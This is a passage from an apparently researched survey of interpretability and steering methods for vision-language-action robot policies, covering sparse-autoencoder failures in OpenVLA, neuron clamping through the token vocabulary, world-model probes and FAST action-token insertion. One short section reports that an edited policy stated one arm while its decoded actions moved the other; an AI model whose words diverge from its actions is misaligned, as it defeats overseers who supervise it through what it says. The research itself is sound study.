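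Something more must therefore cause the 0% result. The reconstruction error could move the choice many bins away, although Yi and colleagues' finding that neighboring bins have similar output vectors suggests that small shifts should be more common. The error could also push the same coordinate in the same direction at nearly every step. A single wrong gripper token could make the robot drop the object. Because OpenVLA's output layer also scores ordinary words, the error could make the policy choose a token that doesn't stand for any movement. Recording which token the policy chooses with and without the SAE would distinguish these cases.

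### A replication and a clue

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a better-documented version of the test in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5, set the number of active features to 64, and ran ten episodes on each of 40 LIBERO tasks, replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Without an SAE, OpenVLA succeeded 68.0% of the time and π0.5 about 96%. In the table, a feature counts as "in use" if it is ever active.

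| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Features in use | Success with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 8.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 99.7% | 40.6% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 99.7% | 14.8% | 95.8% |
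| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 98.4% | 84.9% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

SAEs in π0.5's vision-language backbone did no harm either, with success of at least 95.8%. OpenVLA's collapse is therefore real, and Jin and colleagues accept that binning explains it. They add that errors compound from one step to the next.

However, they also report that in failed episodes the policy typically falls into near-zero actions and stays there, which fits poorly with small slips. Because the arm stops moving, the image stops changing, and nothing prompts a different action. A command of 0.3 is about 38 bins from zero, so one-bin slips could turn a normal movement into a stall only indirectly, by first moving the arm into a scene where the policy tends to pause.

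Lost information would explain a stall more directly. Suppose one direction in OpenVLA's residual stream accounted for 99.9% of the variance, and the other 4,095 shared the rest. An SAE that reproduced only that direction would score 0.999 but lose everything else, possibly including where the bowl is. Without those details, the policy might output the most common action in its training data, which could well be a very small movement.

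Some of Jin and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. At layer 16, the SAE used about 1,000 features to represent 4,096-dimensional activations. The researchers also trained probes to predict an OpenVLA episode's success from its average activations. On the Spatial suite, the probes reached 97.6% balanced accuracy with the original activations but only 79.4% with the SAE features, which had lost information related to success.

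A shortage of features can't be the whole explanation, though. The SAE at layer 5 of π0.5's action expert used only about 150 features to reconstruct activations of 1,024 numbers, and the policy still succeeded 95.8% of the time. The SAE at OpenVLA's layer 0 used nearly all its features, but the policy completed no tasks.

### Continuous policies can collapse too

If continuous outputs made a policy robust to having its activations replaced with SAE reconstructions, all continuous policies should tolerate the replacement. Grant and colleagues tested five continuous policies with two kinds of SAE. A per-token SAE encodes the activation at each position separately. A mean-pooled SAE, which made π0.5 fail in the earlier example, encodes the average over all positions and writes the same reconstruction back to every one. In π0.5's action expert, this erases the difference between the beginning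 and end of a movement.

The success rates below are averages over layers.

| Policy | Output type | No SAE | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | flow matching | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | flow matching | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | flow matching | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
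| GR00T N1.5 (diffusion transformer) | diffusion / flow matching | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Output type doesn't account for these results. π0.5 and X-VLA both use flow matching, but pooling ruins π0.5's performance, while X-VLA loses 45 points with a per-token SAE, despite its continuous head, and does 30 points better with a pooled one. Grant and colleagues attribute the pattern to the residual stream, where π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT store different information at different action positions, while the other three policies have nearly the same activations at every position.

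Results from a third kind of SAE support this account. This SAE is trained to produce similar features at neighboring time steps, which makes the phases of a movement hard to tell apart. In π0.5, the reconstruction error rose only from 0.018 to 0.026, but success fell from 81.3% to 71.5%. All five policies did worse with this SAE than with the per-token one.

An SAE can preserve routine behavior and still lose the signal that an operator wants to edit. Grant and colleagues removed X-VLA's instruction and supplied the goal by adding a vector to its activations. When they first passed those activations through a per-token SAE, the policy completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 episodes. With a mean-pooled SAE and a pooled version of the vector, it completed 2. With its normal instruction, however, X-VLA is the policy that benefits from pooling.

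The number of active features also affects how often the policy succeeds. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 with per-token SAEs at two layers of the action expert. With 32 active features, π0.5 succeeded in 109 of 240 episodes (45%). With 128, it succeeded in 205 (85%), about the same as without an SAE. Using 128 active features might also recover some of the success that OpenVLA loses with an SAE, but neither Grant and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report trying this.

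π0.5 can even reproduce OpenVLA's pattern across layers. With mean-pooled SAEs in its vision-language backbone, success on the Object suite was 0% at layers 0 to 12 and 60–85% at layers 14 to 17. This policy doesn't output action tokens, so total failure in early layers with partial recovery near the end isn't specific to them. The cause may differ, since π0.5's action expert reads from the backbone at every layer, and a late change reaches fewer of the expert's layers.

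The most striking reversals came from changing the write-back method. In single matched settings with mean-pooled SAEs, switching from replacement to residual write-back raised OpenVLA-OFT's success from 0.0% to 73.3%, GR00T's from 2.0% to 82.0% and X-VLA's from 3.3% to 100.0%. The method here can't be exactly the residual formula given earlier, which would restore the unmodified policy whenever the features stay unedited. Grant and colleagues also remark that per-token results would be the same under either method. That would be true if they added the error in the reconstructed average, $\hat{\bar h}-\bar h$, to every position:

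$$h_i'=h_i+(\hat{\bar h}-\bar h).$$

This formula keeps the differences between positions, which pooled replacement destroys. Even if the exact formula was different, changing how the SAE's output was returned to a policy with a regression head raised its success rate from 0% to 73%. A 0% success rate is therefore not enough to show that action tokens cause the failure.

### OpenVLA against OpenVLA-OFT

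The SAE also has more chances to harm performance in OpenVLA than in OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA produces one action at a time and needs seven passes through the language model for each, so a 200-step episode takes 1,400 passes. OpenVLA-OFT produces eight actions per pass, so the same episode takes 25. Unlike OpenVLA, it also doesn't feed each chosen token into the prediction of the next one. Either of these differences, or the differences in attention and training loss, could explain part of the gap.

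Leaving an edit on for longer does more harm in continuous policies too. Jin and colleagues switched off one highly ranked feature in the last layer of π0.5's action expert, starting from situations where the unmodified policy succeeds. The success rate was 83.9% when the feature was off for only the last 10 steps before the task would normally end, 71.1% when it was off for the last 30, and 16.7% when it was off for the whole episode.

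Grant and colleagues gave the two 7-billion-parameter policies identical images and compared their average activations at each layer. Cosine similarity exceeded 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, fell from 0.997 to 0.980 over layers 16 to 28, and was between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. In that layer, versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on different task suites were more similar to each other, at 0.973 to 0.992. Grant and colleagues conclude that the action head changes late layers more than the choice of training tasks does, though the other differences in training could contribute.

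This similarity is some evidence for their original claim. If the early layers are almost the same, a reconstruction error there enters almost the same computation in both policies. Yet OpenVLA fails completely while OpenVLA-OFT mostly keeps working, so the cause would be in the late layers, the decoding or the head.

But average activations are a coarse measure. Two vectors with a large shared component can have a cosine similarity of 0.999 even if they differ completely in a component about 3% as long, and that smaller component could carry the details of the scene. Averaging over images also removes the variation a policy needs in order to respond to each image. The researchers also trained separate SAEs for the two policies, so the errors may have differed in size and content.

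### Switching off features in OpenVLA and π0.5

Edits with residual write-back can change what OpenVLA does, whether or not replacement works. Jin and colleagues use the gripper's path to choose which features to edit. An algorithm finds the fewest waypoints that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. Similar waypoints from different episodes of a task form an event, such as a grasp or a release. A feature ranks highly if its activation spikes, rises or falls around these events. The researchers then multiply a high-ranking feature's coefficient by a factor $\alpha$ and run the policy. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 switches the feature off.

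Switching off one of the five top-ranked features in OpenVLA's last layer lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off randomly chosen features left it at 68.7%. This result contradicts the broad claim that tokens prevent SAE intervention, as does other researchers' work on clamping individual OpenVLA neurons without an SAE. However, Jin and colleagues edited only OpenVLA's last layer, the one layer Grant and colleagues had already found to be an exception.

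In π0.5, the effect of an edit depended heavily on its location. Switching off single features in the vision-language backbone never changed average success by more than 3 points. In the action expert, switching off a top-ranked feature reduced success to between 0% and 15%, while switching off random features left it between 73% and 96%. The flow-matching head was the same for all these edits, so we can learn little about output type by comparing one layer of OpenVLA with one layer of π0.5.

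Milder edits provide no evidence that bins make a policy fragile. Jin and colleagues reduced the top-ranked feature in the last layer to 60% of its normal strength. OpenVLA then succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 72.0% without the edit, while π0.5 fell from 99.0% to 77.0%. Edits of equal size in random directions lowered π0.5 only to 89.0%, so the choice of feature mattered for π0.5. If small changes to activations easily sent OpenVLA to the wrong bin, this edit should have hurt its performance more. But the edits may not have been equally large relative to each policy's activations, and errors introduced in OpenVLA's earlier layers have more computation in which to grow.

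The effects also extended to other tasks. When the researchers switched off OpenVLA features chosen for one task, success fell by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 on a different one. A milder edit to π0.5 lowered success by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. The features seem to contribute to manipulation in general, so removing one mostly makes the robot worse across tasks.

The best evidence of a useful edit comes from π0.5. Amplifying one feature by a factor of 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and it still completed the task in all 30 episodes. Another feature added 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 episodes. The event ranking had selected only the second feature, while the first came from a random sample. In a follow-up with two new features, one raised the bowl by 0.9 cm, and the other raised a milk carton no more than a random feature did. On a physical arm, scaling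 features changed how closely π0.5 approached the chips named in the instruction, but the researchers couldn't reliably make it choose a color.

They didn't run a matching lift test on OpenVLA, but they found that switching off event-related features moved its gripper path by 4.5 cm on average in episodes that still succeeded, compared with 1.8 cm for random features. So OpenVLA's movements can change without the task failing, but this test didn't aim for a particular change. These experiments therefore don't directly compare the two output types on the kind of edit an operator would want.

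### Opening Magma's gripper

A second token policy provides a more direct challenge because the researchers used replacement. In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues steered a policy modeled on Magma, a multimodal model whose text decoder is Llama 3 8B. The decoder scores the tokens in a vocabulary, and a later step converts the result into a robot command. The paper describes the actions as discrete.

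Khan and colleagues didn't train an SAE for robotics. They took an existing one for Llama's layer 25, several layers before the end. They then collected pairs of similar scenes in which the gripper should open in one and close in the other. The average difference between the features in each pair gave a steering vector, $v$. At run time they encoded the activation, added the vector and put the decoded result in place of the original:

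$$h'=W_d\,(z+\alpha v)+b .$$

In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, the gripper was open more of the time. One feature had an especially strong effect, but amplifying it also activated others, so the edit wasn't limited to opening the gripper.

The experiment shows that an SAE intervention by replacement, applied outside the last layer, can shift one discrete choice in a token policy. It's weak evidence that the policy would still work if replacement were applied to all its action tokens. The paper doesn't report whether the robot completed the task, how many episodes it attempted or what a random edit would have done. A robot that had stalled with its gripper open could produce the same measurement. Khan and colleagues also concentrated on the final action token. If the gripper token comes last, as in OpenVLA, the tokens for moving the arm came from unmodified activations.

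### How to isolate the head

A first test wouldn't require any training. Researchers could keep OpenVLA and its SAE as they are and change only the last step, from picking the top bin to averaging the bin centers $c_k$ by probability:

$$\hat a=\sum_{k=1}^{256}p_k\,c_k .$$

The bin nearest to $\hat a$ would be the input for the next token. The researchers would first need to confirm that OpenVLA performs normally with averaging and no SAE, because averaging two distant bins can produce a bad movement. If abrupt switches between bins cause the collapse, averaging should restore much of OpenVLA's success. If the arm still stalls, the damage happens before the model chooses a bin.

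A stronger test needs two policies that differ only in their output heads. Kim and colleagues' breakdown of OpenVLA-OFT's gains includes a binned and a continuous version that come close, since both predict eight-step chunks in one pass. Giving the binned version an output network as large as the continuous version's would improve the match, though the training losses would still differ.

Researchers could then fit per-token SAEs with the same settings to both and increase the reconstruction error gradually:

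$$h'=h+\lambda(\hat h-h).$$

At $\lambda=0$ the policy is unmodified, and at $\lambda=1$ the reconstruction replaces the activation. Comparing success at equal relative error, $\lambda\|\hat h-h\|/\|h\|$, would keep one action head from looking more robust only because its SAE is better. Adding random errors of the same length would show whether the damage comes from the size of the error or from the information the SAE leaves out. If the binned policy fails at much smaller errors of both kinds than the continuous policy does, binned action tokens make this form of intervention harder. If both policies tolerate random errors but fail with the SAE's, the SAE needs to be improved before the failure can be attributed to the action head.

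## Reading and clamping neurons through the token vocabulary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) labeled single neurons with words from the policy's own vocabulary. This meant they didn't have to train a sparse autoencoder on recorded activations and then name its features. They studied OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which output action tokens from the same vocabulary as ordinary words. An experimenter can therefore link a neuron to the word "slow" without running the robot, then fix the neuron's activation and check whether the arm slows down.

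### How a neuron gets a name

Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward part, which processes the vector $x$ at each position separately. It computes one activation $f_i(x)$ per neuron and multiplies the list of activations by a fixed matrix. This is the same as a weighted sum of the matrix's rows:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i .$$

The row $w_i$ is the neuron's value vector, which gives the direction of the neuron's output. Training fixes this direction, while the observation determines how active the neuron is. OpenVLA has about 352,000 such neurons.

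The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so value vectors lie in the same space as the final activation, which the output matrix $U$ turns into a score for each token. Multiplying neuron $i$'s value vector $w_i$ by $U$ gives the token scores $s_i=Uw_i$, which show which tokens the neuron promotes. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) developed this reading for language models and used it to cut GPT-2's toxic output by almost half.

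To steer a policy, Häon and colleagues choose a set $S$ of neurons with related top tokens and clamp them, which means replacing their activations with a constant $\alpha$. The layer's output changes by

$$\Delta=\sum_{i\in S}\big(\alpha-f_i(x)\big)\,w_i .$$

A toy policy has two numbers in its residual stream and a vocabulary of two word tokens and two movement tokens. One neuron in the last layer has the value vector $w=(1,\,0.5)$ and a current activation of 0.2. The final residual-stream activation is $h=(0.2,\,2)$.

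| Token | Row of $U$ | Projection of $w$ | Score before | Clamped to 2 | Clamped to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fast" | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | **8.0** |
| "cup" | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| move 1 cm | (0, 1.2) | 0.6 | **2.4** | 3.48 | 4.68 |
| move 3 cm | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.2 | **4.9** | 7.9 |

The projection ranks "fast" first and the 3 cm movement second, so an experimenter would label this neuron "fast". Clamping it to 2 adds $1.8\,w$ to the final activation, and the policy switches from the 1 cm movement to the 3 cm one. Clamping it to 4 makes the policy output the word "fast", which isn't a movement.

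The toy policy leaves out normalization, and its neuron sits in the last layer. In a real policy, later layers can amplify a neuron's contribution, cancel it or use it for something else, so the top tokens are a guess about what the neuron does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly says that readings from the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a whole intermediate activation, are correlational until someone intervenes.

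### What survives robot training

After training on robot data, a VLA outputs only action tokens, so its neurons might have lost their links to words. To check, Häon and colleagues drew ten random value vectors from each of the 18 layers of π0-FAST and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0-FAST was built from. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. The two models had similar proportions of meaningful vectors. In π0-FAST, one neuron in layer 15 promoted "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and one in layer 18 promoted Spanish first names.

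Action tokens had also spread through the network, making up at least a few percent of the top 100 tokens in every layer of both policies and the largest share in the last layer. The researchers conclude that VLAs refine their control decisions from the earliest layers on, instead of processing the task first and then the movement. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a value vector can point toward an action token without affecting the chosen action.

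Further training on one robot mainly changed the action tokens. In a version of π0-FAST trained on the DROID recordings, some action tokens became much more common among the top tokens and others became rarer. Common words from the task instructions appeared only about 1.2 times as often as before.

### Fast, slow and up in simulation

The main steering test used OpenVLA on the ten multistep tasks of LIBERO-Long. Häon and colleagues hand-picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 neurons and clamped them to values between 2 and 20. They ran ten rollouts per task in each setting. The gripper moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% farther in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardized effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the difference was negligible in at least one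 setting.

Since this average compares two edits, it doesn't show whether "fast" sped the arm up or "slow" slowed it down. An arm swinging about uselessly can also produce a larger displacement.

The researchers also tested where in the network clamping works. They used an algorithm to group neurons by the meaning of their top tokens, then clamped the group closest to "up" in the early half of the layers, the late half or all of them. Average displacement was 0.007 for the early layers, 0.086 for the late layers and 0.098 for all layers. These results fit the idea that a value vector acts most directly when few layers remain to transform it, but the effect sizes were small (at most 0.38).

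### The clamp on a real arm

For the physical tests, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on a UR5 arm. In one task the robot put a toy penguin in a basket, and the 75 demonstrations were split evenly between low, medium and high lifts. In the other it put a toy seal on a plate, with 120 demonstrations at three speeds. The demonstrations covered all the behaviors the researchers wanted to bring out, but the prompts never mentioned height or speed.

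Each edit clamped six neurons to 10. The baselines were no edit, six random neurons clamped to the same value, and extra words in the prompt, such as "low place penguin in basket". Every condition had ten rollouts.

The "low" edit produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" edit produced the smallest steps. Both had more effect than changing the prompt. With the "high" and "fast" edits, the movement looked similar to movement with no edit. The researchers suggest that the policy may already treat its default movement as high and fast.

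In the speed test, however, the robot executed only the unedited prediction. The researchers computed the steered predictions from the same camera images. This makes the predictions directly comparable, but it can't show how the policy would behave once slower movements changed the images it received. Only the penguin task tested the clamp in a closed loop on hardware.

The baselines were also weak. The whole evaluation used a single random cluster, and setting different neurons to 10 doesn't guarantee edits of equal size. The prompts were ungrammatical, and the penguin policy had been fine-tuned on a single sentence, so there was little reason to expect it to respond to new words.

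The clusters were less pure than their labels suggest. Half of the neurons in the "slow" cluster were for "safe", and two of the six "fast" neurons promoted "risk". Two "low" neurons also had "high" among their top ten tokens, and one "high" neuron had "low". A neuron that promotes both words may encode height as a topic but not a direction.

### What the clamp costs

Häon and colleagues report no task success rates. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, provide them for fixed clamps on OpenVLA. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, their results are:

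| Clamp value | Success when steering height | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% |

The height clamp looks harmless at values up to 10, but it had almost no effect, changing average gripper height by at most 1.6 cm on any suite. At 20, the policy mostly failed and average height *fell* on all four suites, while speed rose on two and dropped on the other two. Häon and colleagues included 20 in the range they tested, so some of their largest displacements may have come from a policy that could no longer do its task.

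This isn't an exact repeat of the experiment by Babu and colleagues, who selected ten neurons for motion in general, using words that included both "up" and "down". If the fixed clamps used that set, opposing neurons could have partly cancelled each other out.

The paper's proposed remedy is to adjust the clamp while the robot moves. One controller sets the clamp's strength from the gap between the current and desired height or speed, and another learns the strength for each task by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success. The learned controller raised LIBERO success to 76.1% when steering speed, but average speed stayed within 0.3 cm/s of the unsteered policy's on every suite, so the steering had almost no effect. Results were better on simulated BridgeData tasks, where speed rose from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success rose from 40% to 48.9%.

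Clamping can steer OpenVLA much more strongly than these averages suggest. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), clamping one named sparse feature moved the arm 5 to 22 cm in the intended direction within twenty steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For those 12, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random controls added no more than 8 points. The weak effects of word-matched neurons therefore seem to result from the choice of what to clamp, not from a limit imposed by action tokens.

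### What a shared vocabulary gives the interpreter

When words and actions share one output matrix, a researcher can search hundreds of thousands of neurons for a concept before running any rollouts, and can compare a policy with the model it was trained from in the same terms. The logit lens works on OpenVLA and π0-FAST, where the projection returns both word and action tokens, so Jin and colleagues are too broad in writing that it doesn't transfer to VLAs because actions belong to a control space. For example, the top token for one neuron in OpenVLA's "up" cluster is "up", and the second is an action token that decodes to 0.428.

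That entry also shows that the dictionary's action tokens, unlike its words, cannot be interpreted without their position in the sequence. OpenVLA uses the same 256 tokens for all seven coordinates, so 0.428 can mean a shift, a rotation or a gripper command.

Sharing a vocabulary doesn't guarantee that words and actions share a mechanism. In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) studied G0.5, a policy that outputs a short plan, a token naming the arm to use and then its action tokens in one stream. They read its activations with a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how a change in one layer will affect the final output. Swapping "left" and "right" along the lens's directions flipped the stated side in 88% of the plans that named one. The swap redirected none of 35 reaches, while changing the word in the instruction redirected 29%.

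G0.5 has 6 attention layers and 18 recurrent layers, which carry a running memory along the sequence. The plan's words depended mainly on attention, and the action tokens depended mainly on the recurrent memory. When the researchers forced the plan and arm tokens to the other side, the other arm reached in 9% of cases. When they also swapped in the recurrent memory from a prompt naming that side, it reached in 60%.

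These reaches are decoded action chunks that no robot executed, and with only 35 samples, the true redirection rate could be as high as about 8%. OpenVLA has no recurrent layers, so it may not split words from actions in this way. Still, the result suggests that reading a robot's words may be an unreliable way to supervise it, because the edited policy announced one arm while its decoded actions moved the other or stopped moving.

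### Why a continuous action expert has no dictionary

π0.5's action expert has its own residual stream of 1,024 numbers per position, while the backbone's has 2,048. The backbone's output matrix can't even be multiplied with the expert's value vectors. The expert's own last layer turns activations into motion coordinates, and no row of it corresponds to a word. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that tools built for language models can keep producing plausible numbers in such policies after the numbers have lost their meaning.

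When a policy outputs coordinates, its intermediate layers can still be read as coordinates. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built an "action lens" that applies a policy's own action readout to its intermediate layers. They gave π0.5 and three other policies altered instructions for the same scene and measured how far the intermediate predictions moved. Random sentences moved them most, followed by the name of another object in the scene. Yet when the instruction named a different object, π0.5 still headed for the original one in 86.5% of trials and for the requested one in 13%. The lens showed that the instruction affected the movement, but it didn't reveal the concept behind the effect. Reading a neuron this way might show that it pushes the gripper left and down, but researchers would have to watch the robot to learn whether the neuron stands for "careful".

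The backbone of a continuous policy keeps its token vocabulary, so its neurons can still be read and clamped through that vocabulary, though this steers the actions only indirectly. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) examined DualVLN, a navigation model that produces its actions with a diffusion policy. Neurons for "left", "right" and "forward" remained after training. Clamping the "left" neurons up and the "right" neurons down increased left movements by 7.8% and reduced right movements by 3.0%. But the test covered five episodes, and the paper reports no random clamp for comparison.

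The tokens that affect a policy's behavior are not always readable. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) converted π0's internal text activations back into prompts by picking the nearest vocabulary entries. Most of the prompts were gibberish, yet the policy succeeded with them about 70% of the time on LIBERO's Object and Spatial suites. Those suites are a weak test of whether the prompts carried the task. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded on them about 65% of the time with random sentences, presumably because the scene reveals the task. The Goal suite is a better test, because random sentences cut π0.5's success there to 11.7%. Gibberish taken from π0's first layer of text activations reached 66% on that suite, so it did carry the task in a form that people can't read.

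### Does OpenVLA represent what will happen next?

An operator may care less about the word behind an action than about its consequences. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for a world model, meaning an internal representation of how the scene will change. They averaged the embeddings of each camera image into one vector, $e_t$, and trained probes to predict the change over the next $K$ steps from the policy's activations $a_t$:

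$$f(a_t)\approx e_{t+K}-e_t .$$

Predicting the difference is a harder test than predicting the next scene, which looks almost the same as the current one. The data came from 400 LIBERO episodes. The best probes explained the following share of the variance on held-out data, depending on the suite:

| Steps ahead | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9–18% |
| 3 | 16–32% |
| 10 | 33–55% |
| 30 | 52–67% |

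Probes with access to activations beat probes trained only on the current image embeddings in every case. Middle layers generally worked better than late ones, and linear probes did at least as well as small neural networks. An early OpenVLA checkpoint gave much weaker evidence.

However, 12 of the 16 best probes received both the activations and the embeddings, so part of their advantage could come from having more inputs. Another explanation, simpler than a world model, is that the activations encode the upcoming action, such as moving the arm left, and the probe learns what images usually follow. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to make the robot take actions the policy didn't choose and check whether the policy's activations, given those actions, predict the different outcome.

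Molinari and colleagues propose translating the predicted change into readable features, so that a person could veto an action before the robot carries it out. They didn't build this system or intervene on the directions their probes found. Averaging over image patches also removes the location of each change, which a person would need to tell a cup moving into the gripper from a cup falling off the table. One advantage over vocabulary projection is that a probe needs no token dictionary, so researchers could train the same kind of probe on a policy with a continuous action expert.

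## Frequency-ordered action tokens and steering by editing them

An operator can steer π0-FAST by choosing a few of its action tokens and letting the policy generate the rest, without modifying its neurons. This is practical because the first tokens in each chunk set the overall movement and later ones add detail.

### How FAST turns a movement into tokens

When a robot moves smoothly and receives many commands a second, each binned token is nearly the same as the previous one for that coordinate. *FAST* uses a small transformer to demonstrate the problem. The model had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. With binned tokens, the model's error grew as the researchers sampled the curve more finely, until it only copied its first value.

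The FAST tokenizer removes this repetition in five steps:

1. Rescale each coordinate so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of its training values become −1 and 1.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each coordinate's path as a sum of cosine waves from slow to fast.
3. Multiply the size of each wave by 10 and round to an integer. Most of the fast waves become zero.
4. Write the integers in one row, starting with the slowest wave of every coordinate, then the next slowest, and so on.
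5. Shorten the row with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with one token per integer and repeatedly turns the most frequent adjacent pair in the training data into a new token, here until the vocabulary has 1,024 entries.

For a path $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$, the usual form of the transform gives the coefficients

$$c_k=s_k\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}a_t\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\pi}{H}\big(t+\tfrac12\big)k\Big),\qquad s_0=\sqrt{1/H},\quad s_k=\sqrt{2/H}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1 .$$

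Suppose a chunk has four steps. The sideways commands are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and the forward command is always 0.2. The sideways coefficients are 0.90, −0.54, 0.00 and 0.01, which become 9, −5, 0 and 0. The forward ones become 4, 0, 0 and 0. Interleaving them gives the row

$$9,\;4,\;-5,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0 .$$

If the vocabulary has one token for the pair (9, 4) and another for five zeros, the chunk needs three tokens instead of the eight that binning would need. On real data, FAST reduces the token count more at higher control rates. One second of two-armed shirt folding at 50 commands a second takes 700 binned tokens but about 53 FAST tokens. One second of single-arm control at 5 commands a second takes 35 binned tokens or 20 FAST tokens.

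### What a single edit changes

To decode the row, the tokenizer divides the integers by 10 and adds the waves back together. The table shows the sideways commands after different edits.

| Edit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.80 |
| first coefficient from 9 to 5 | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| second coefficient from −5 to 5 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 1.80 |
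| fourth coefficient from 0 to 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.80 |
| one binned token, at step 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

Every FAST edit changes all four steps. Lowering the first coefficient shifts them all by the same amount, and flipping the sign of the second makes the arm start fast and slow down. The binned edit changes only one command, so the arm brakes suddenly and then speeds up again.

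Only the first coefficient affects the sum, because every other wave adds up to zero over the chunk. If the commands are velocities and the robot carries out the whole chunk, the sum determines how far it moves. Changing where the arm ends up therefore requires changing the slowest waves, which FAST puts first. *FAST* uses this order because predicting the overall shape first made the policy more stable, not to make such edits easier.

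### Inserting tokens into π0-FAST

Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, used this order to steer a π0-FAST model trained on the DROID recordings, with no further training. A user presses a key for left, right, forward, back, up or down. The program converts that direction into velocities for the arm's joints, fills a 10-step chunk with them and tokenizes it. It then fixes $w$ of the resulting tokens $\tilde z_i$, starting at position $b$, and the policy generates the others:

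$$z_i=\tilde z_i\ \text{ for } b\le i<b+w,\qquad z_i\sim p(\,\cdot\mid z_{<i},\,o)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $o$ stands for the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions. The policy can still use all of these to adapt the rest of the movement to the scene.

In the first experiment, four blocks surrounded a bowl, and the instruction was to put "the block" in the bowl, without specifying which one. The researchers inserted tokens for one direction and recorded whether the robot picked up the block on that side. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the gripper traveled.

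| Tokens inserted | Picked the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.663 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 |

A random choice among the four blocks would match the intended one 25% of the time, so a single token gave little control. The full sequences had 8 to 36 tokens, so two tokens were enough to direct a chunk even though the policy generated most of it. The rates are consistent with 16 trials per row, in which case 94% and 100% differ by one trial.

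The first token may have been too weak because it may set only some of the joints that must turn together to move the hand sideways. This policy outputs eight coordinates, one for each of the seven joints and one for the gripper, so the slowest waves fill the first eight places in the row.

Larger windows made the robot overshoot the block more often, which fits the decline in path efficiency. But the 0.724 for one token isn't a clean baseline, because the average includes only successful trials, and in many of the one-token successes the policy may have been heading for that block anyway.

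### Are the low frequencies responsible?

Chan and Kao then inserted two tokens at a time and moved the starting position from the first token to the fourth. The robot chose the intended block less often when the insertion started later, though it still picked up a block and put it in the bowl. They conclude that low-frequency tokens steer the policy more effectively than high-frequency ones.

The arithmetic supports this conclusion, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If the program fills the chunk by repeating one velocity, all the waves except the slowest are zero. Later steering tokens would then contain mostly zeros and no direction, so they would fail to steer regardless of their frequency. The test also stopped at the fourth token of sequences with up to 36, so most of the higher frequencies were not tested.

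The program can also misalign coefficients, because it fixes tokens by their place in the sequence and tokens stand for different numbers of coefficients. Suppose the policy's own first token covers three coefficients and the steering chunk's first token covers one. A steering token inserted in second place then starts two coefficients too late and may set the wrong joint. To test the effect of frequency alone, an experimenter would change the coefficients by equal amounts at each frequency and then tokenize the result.

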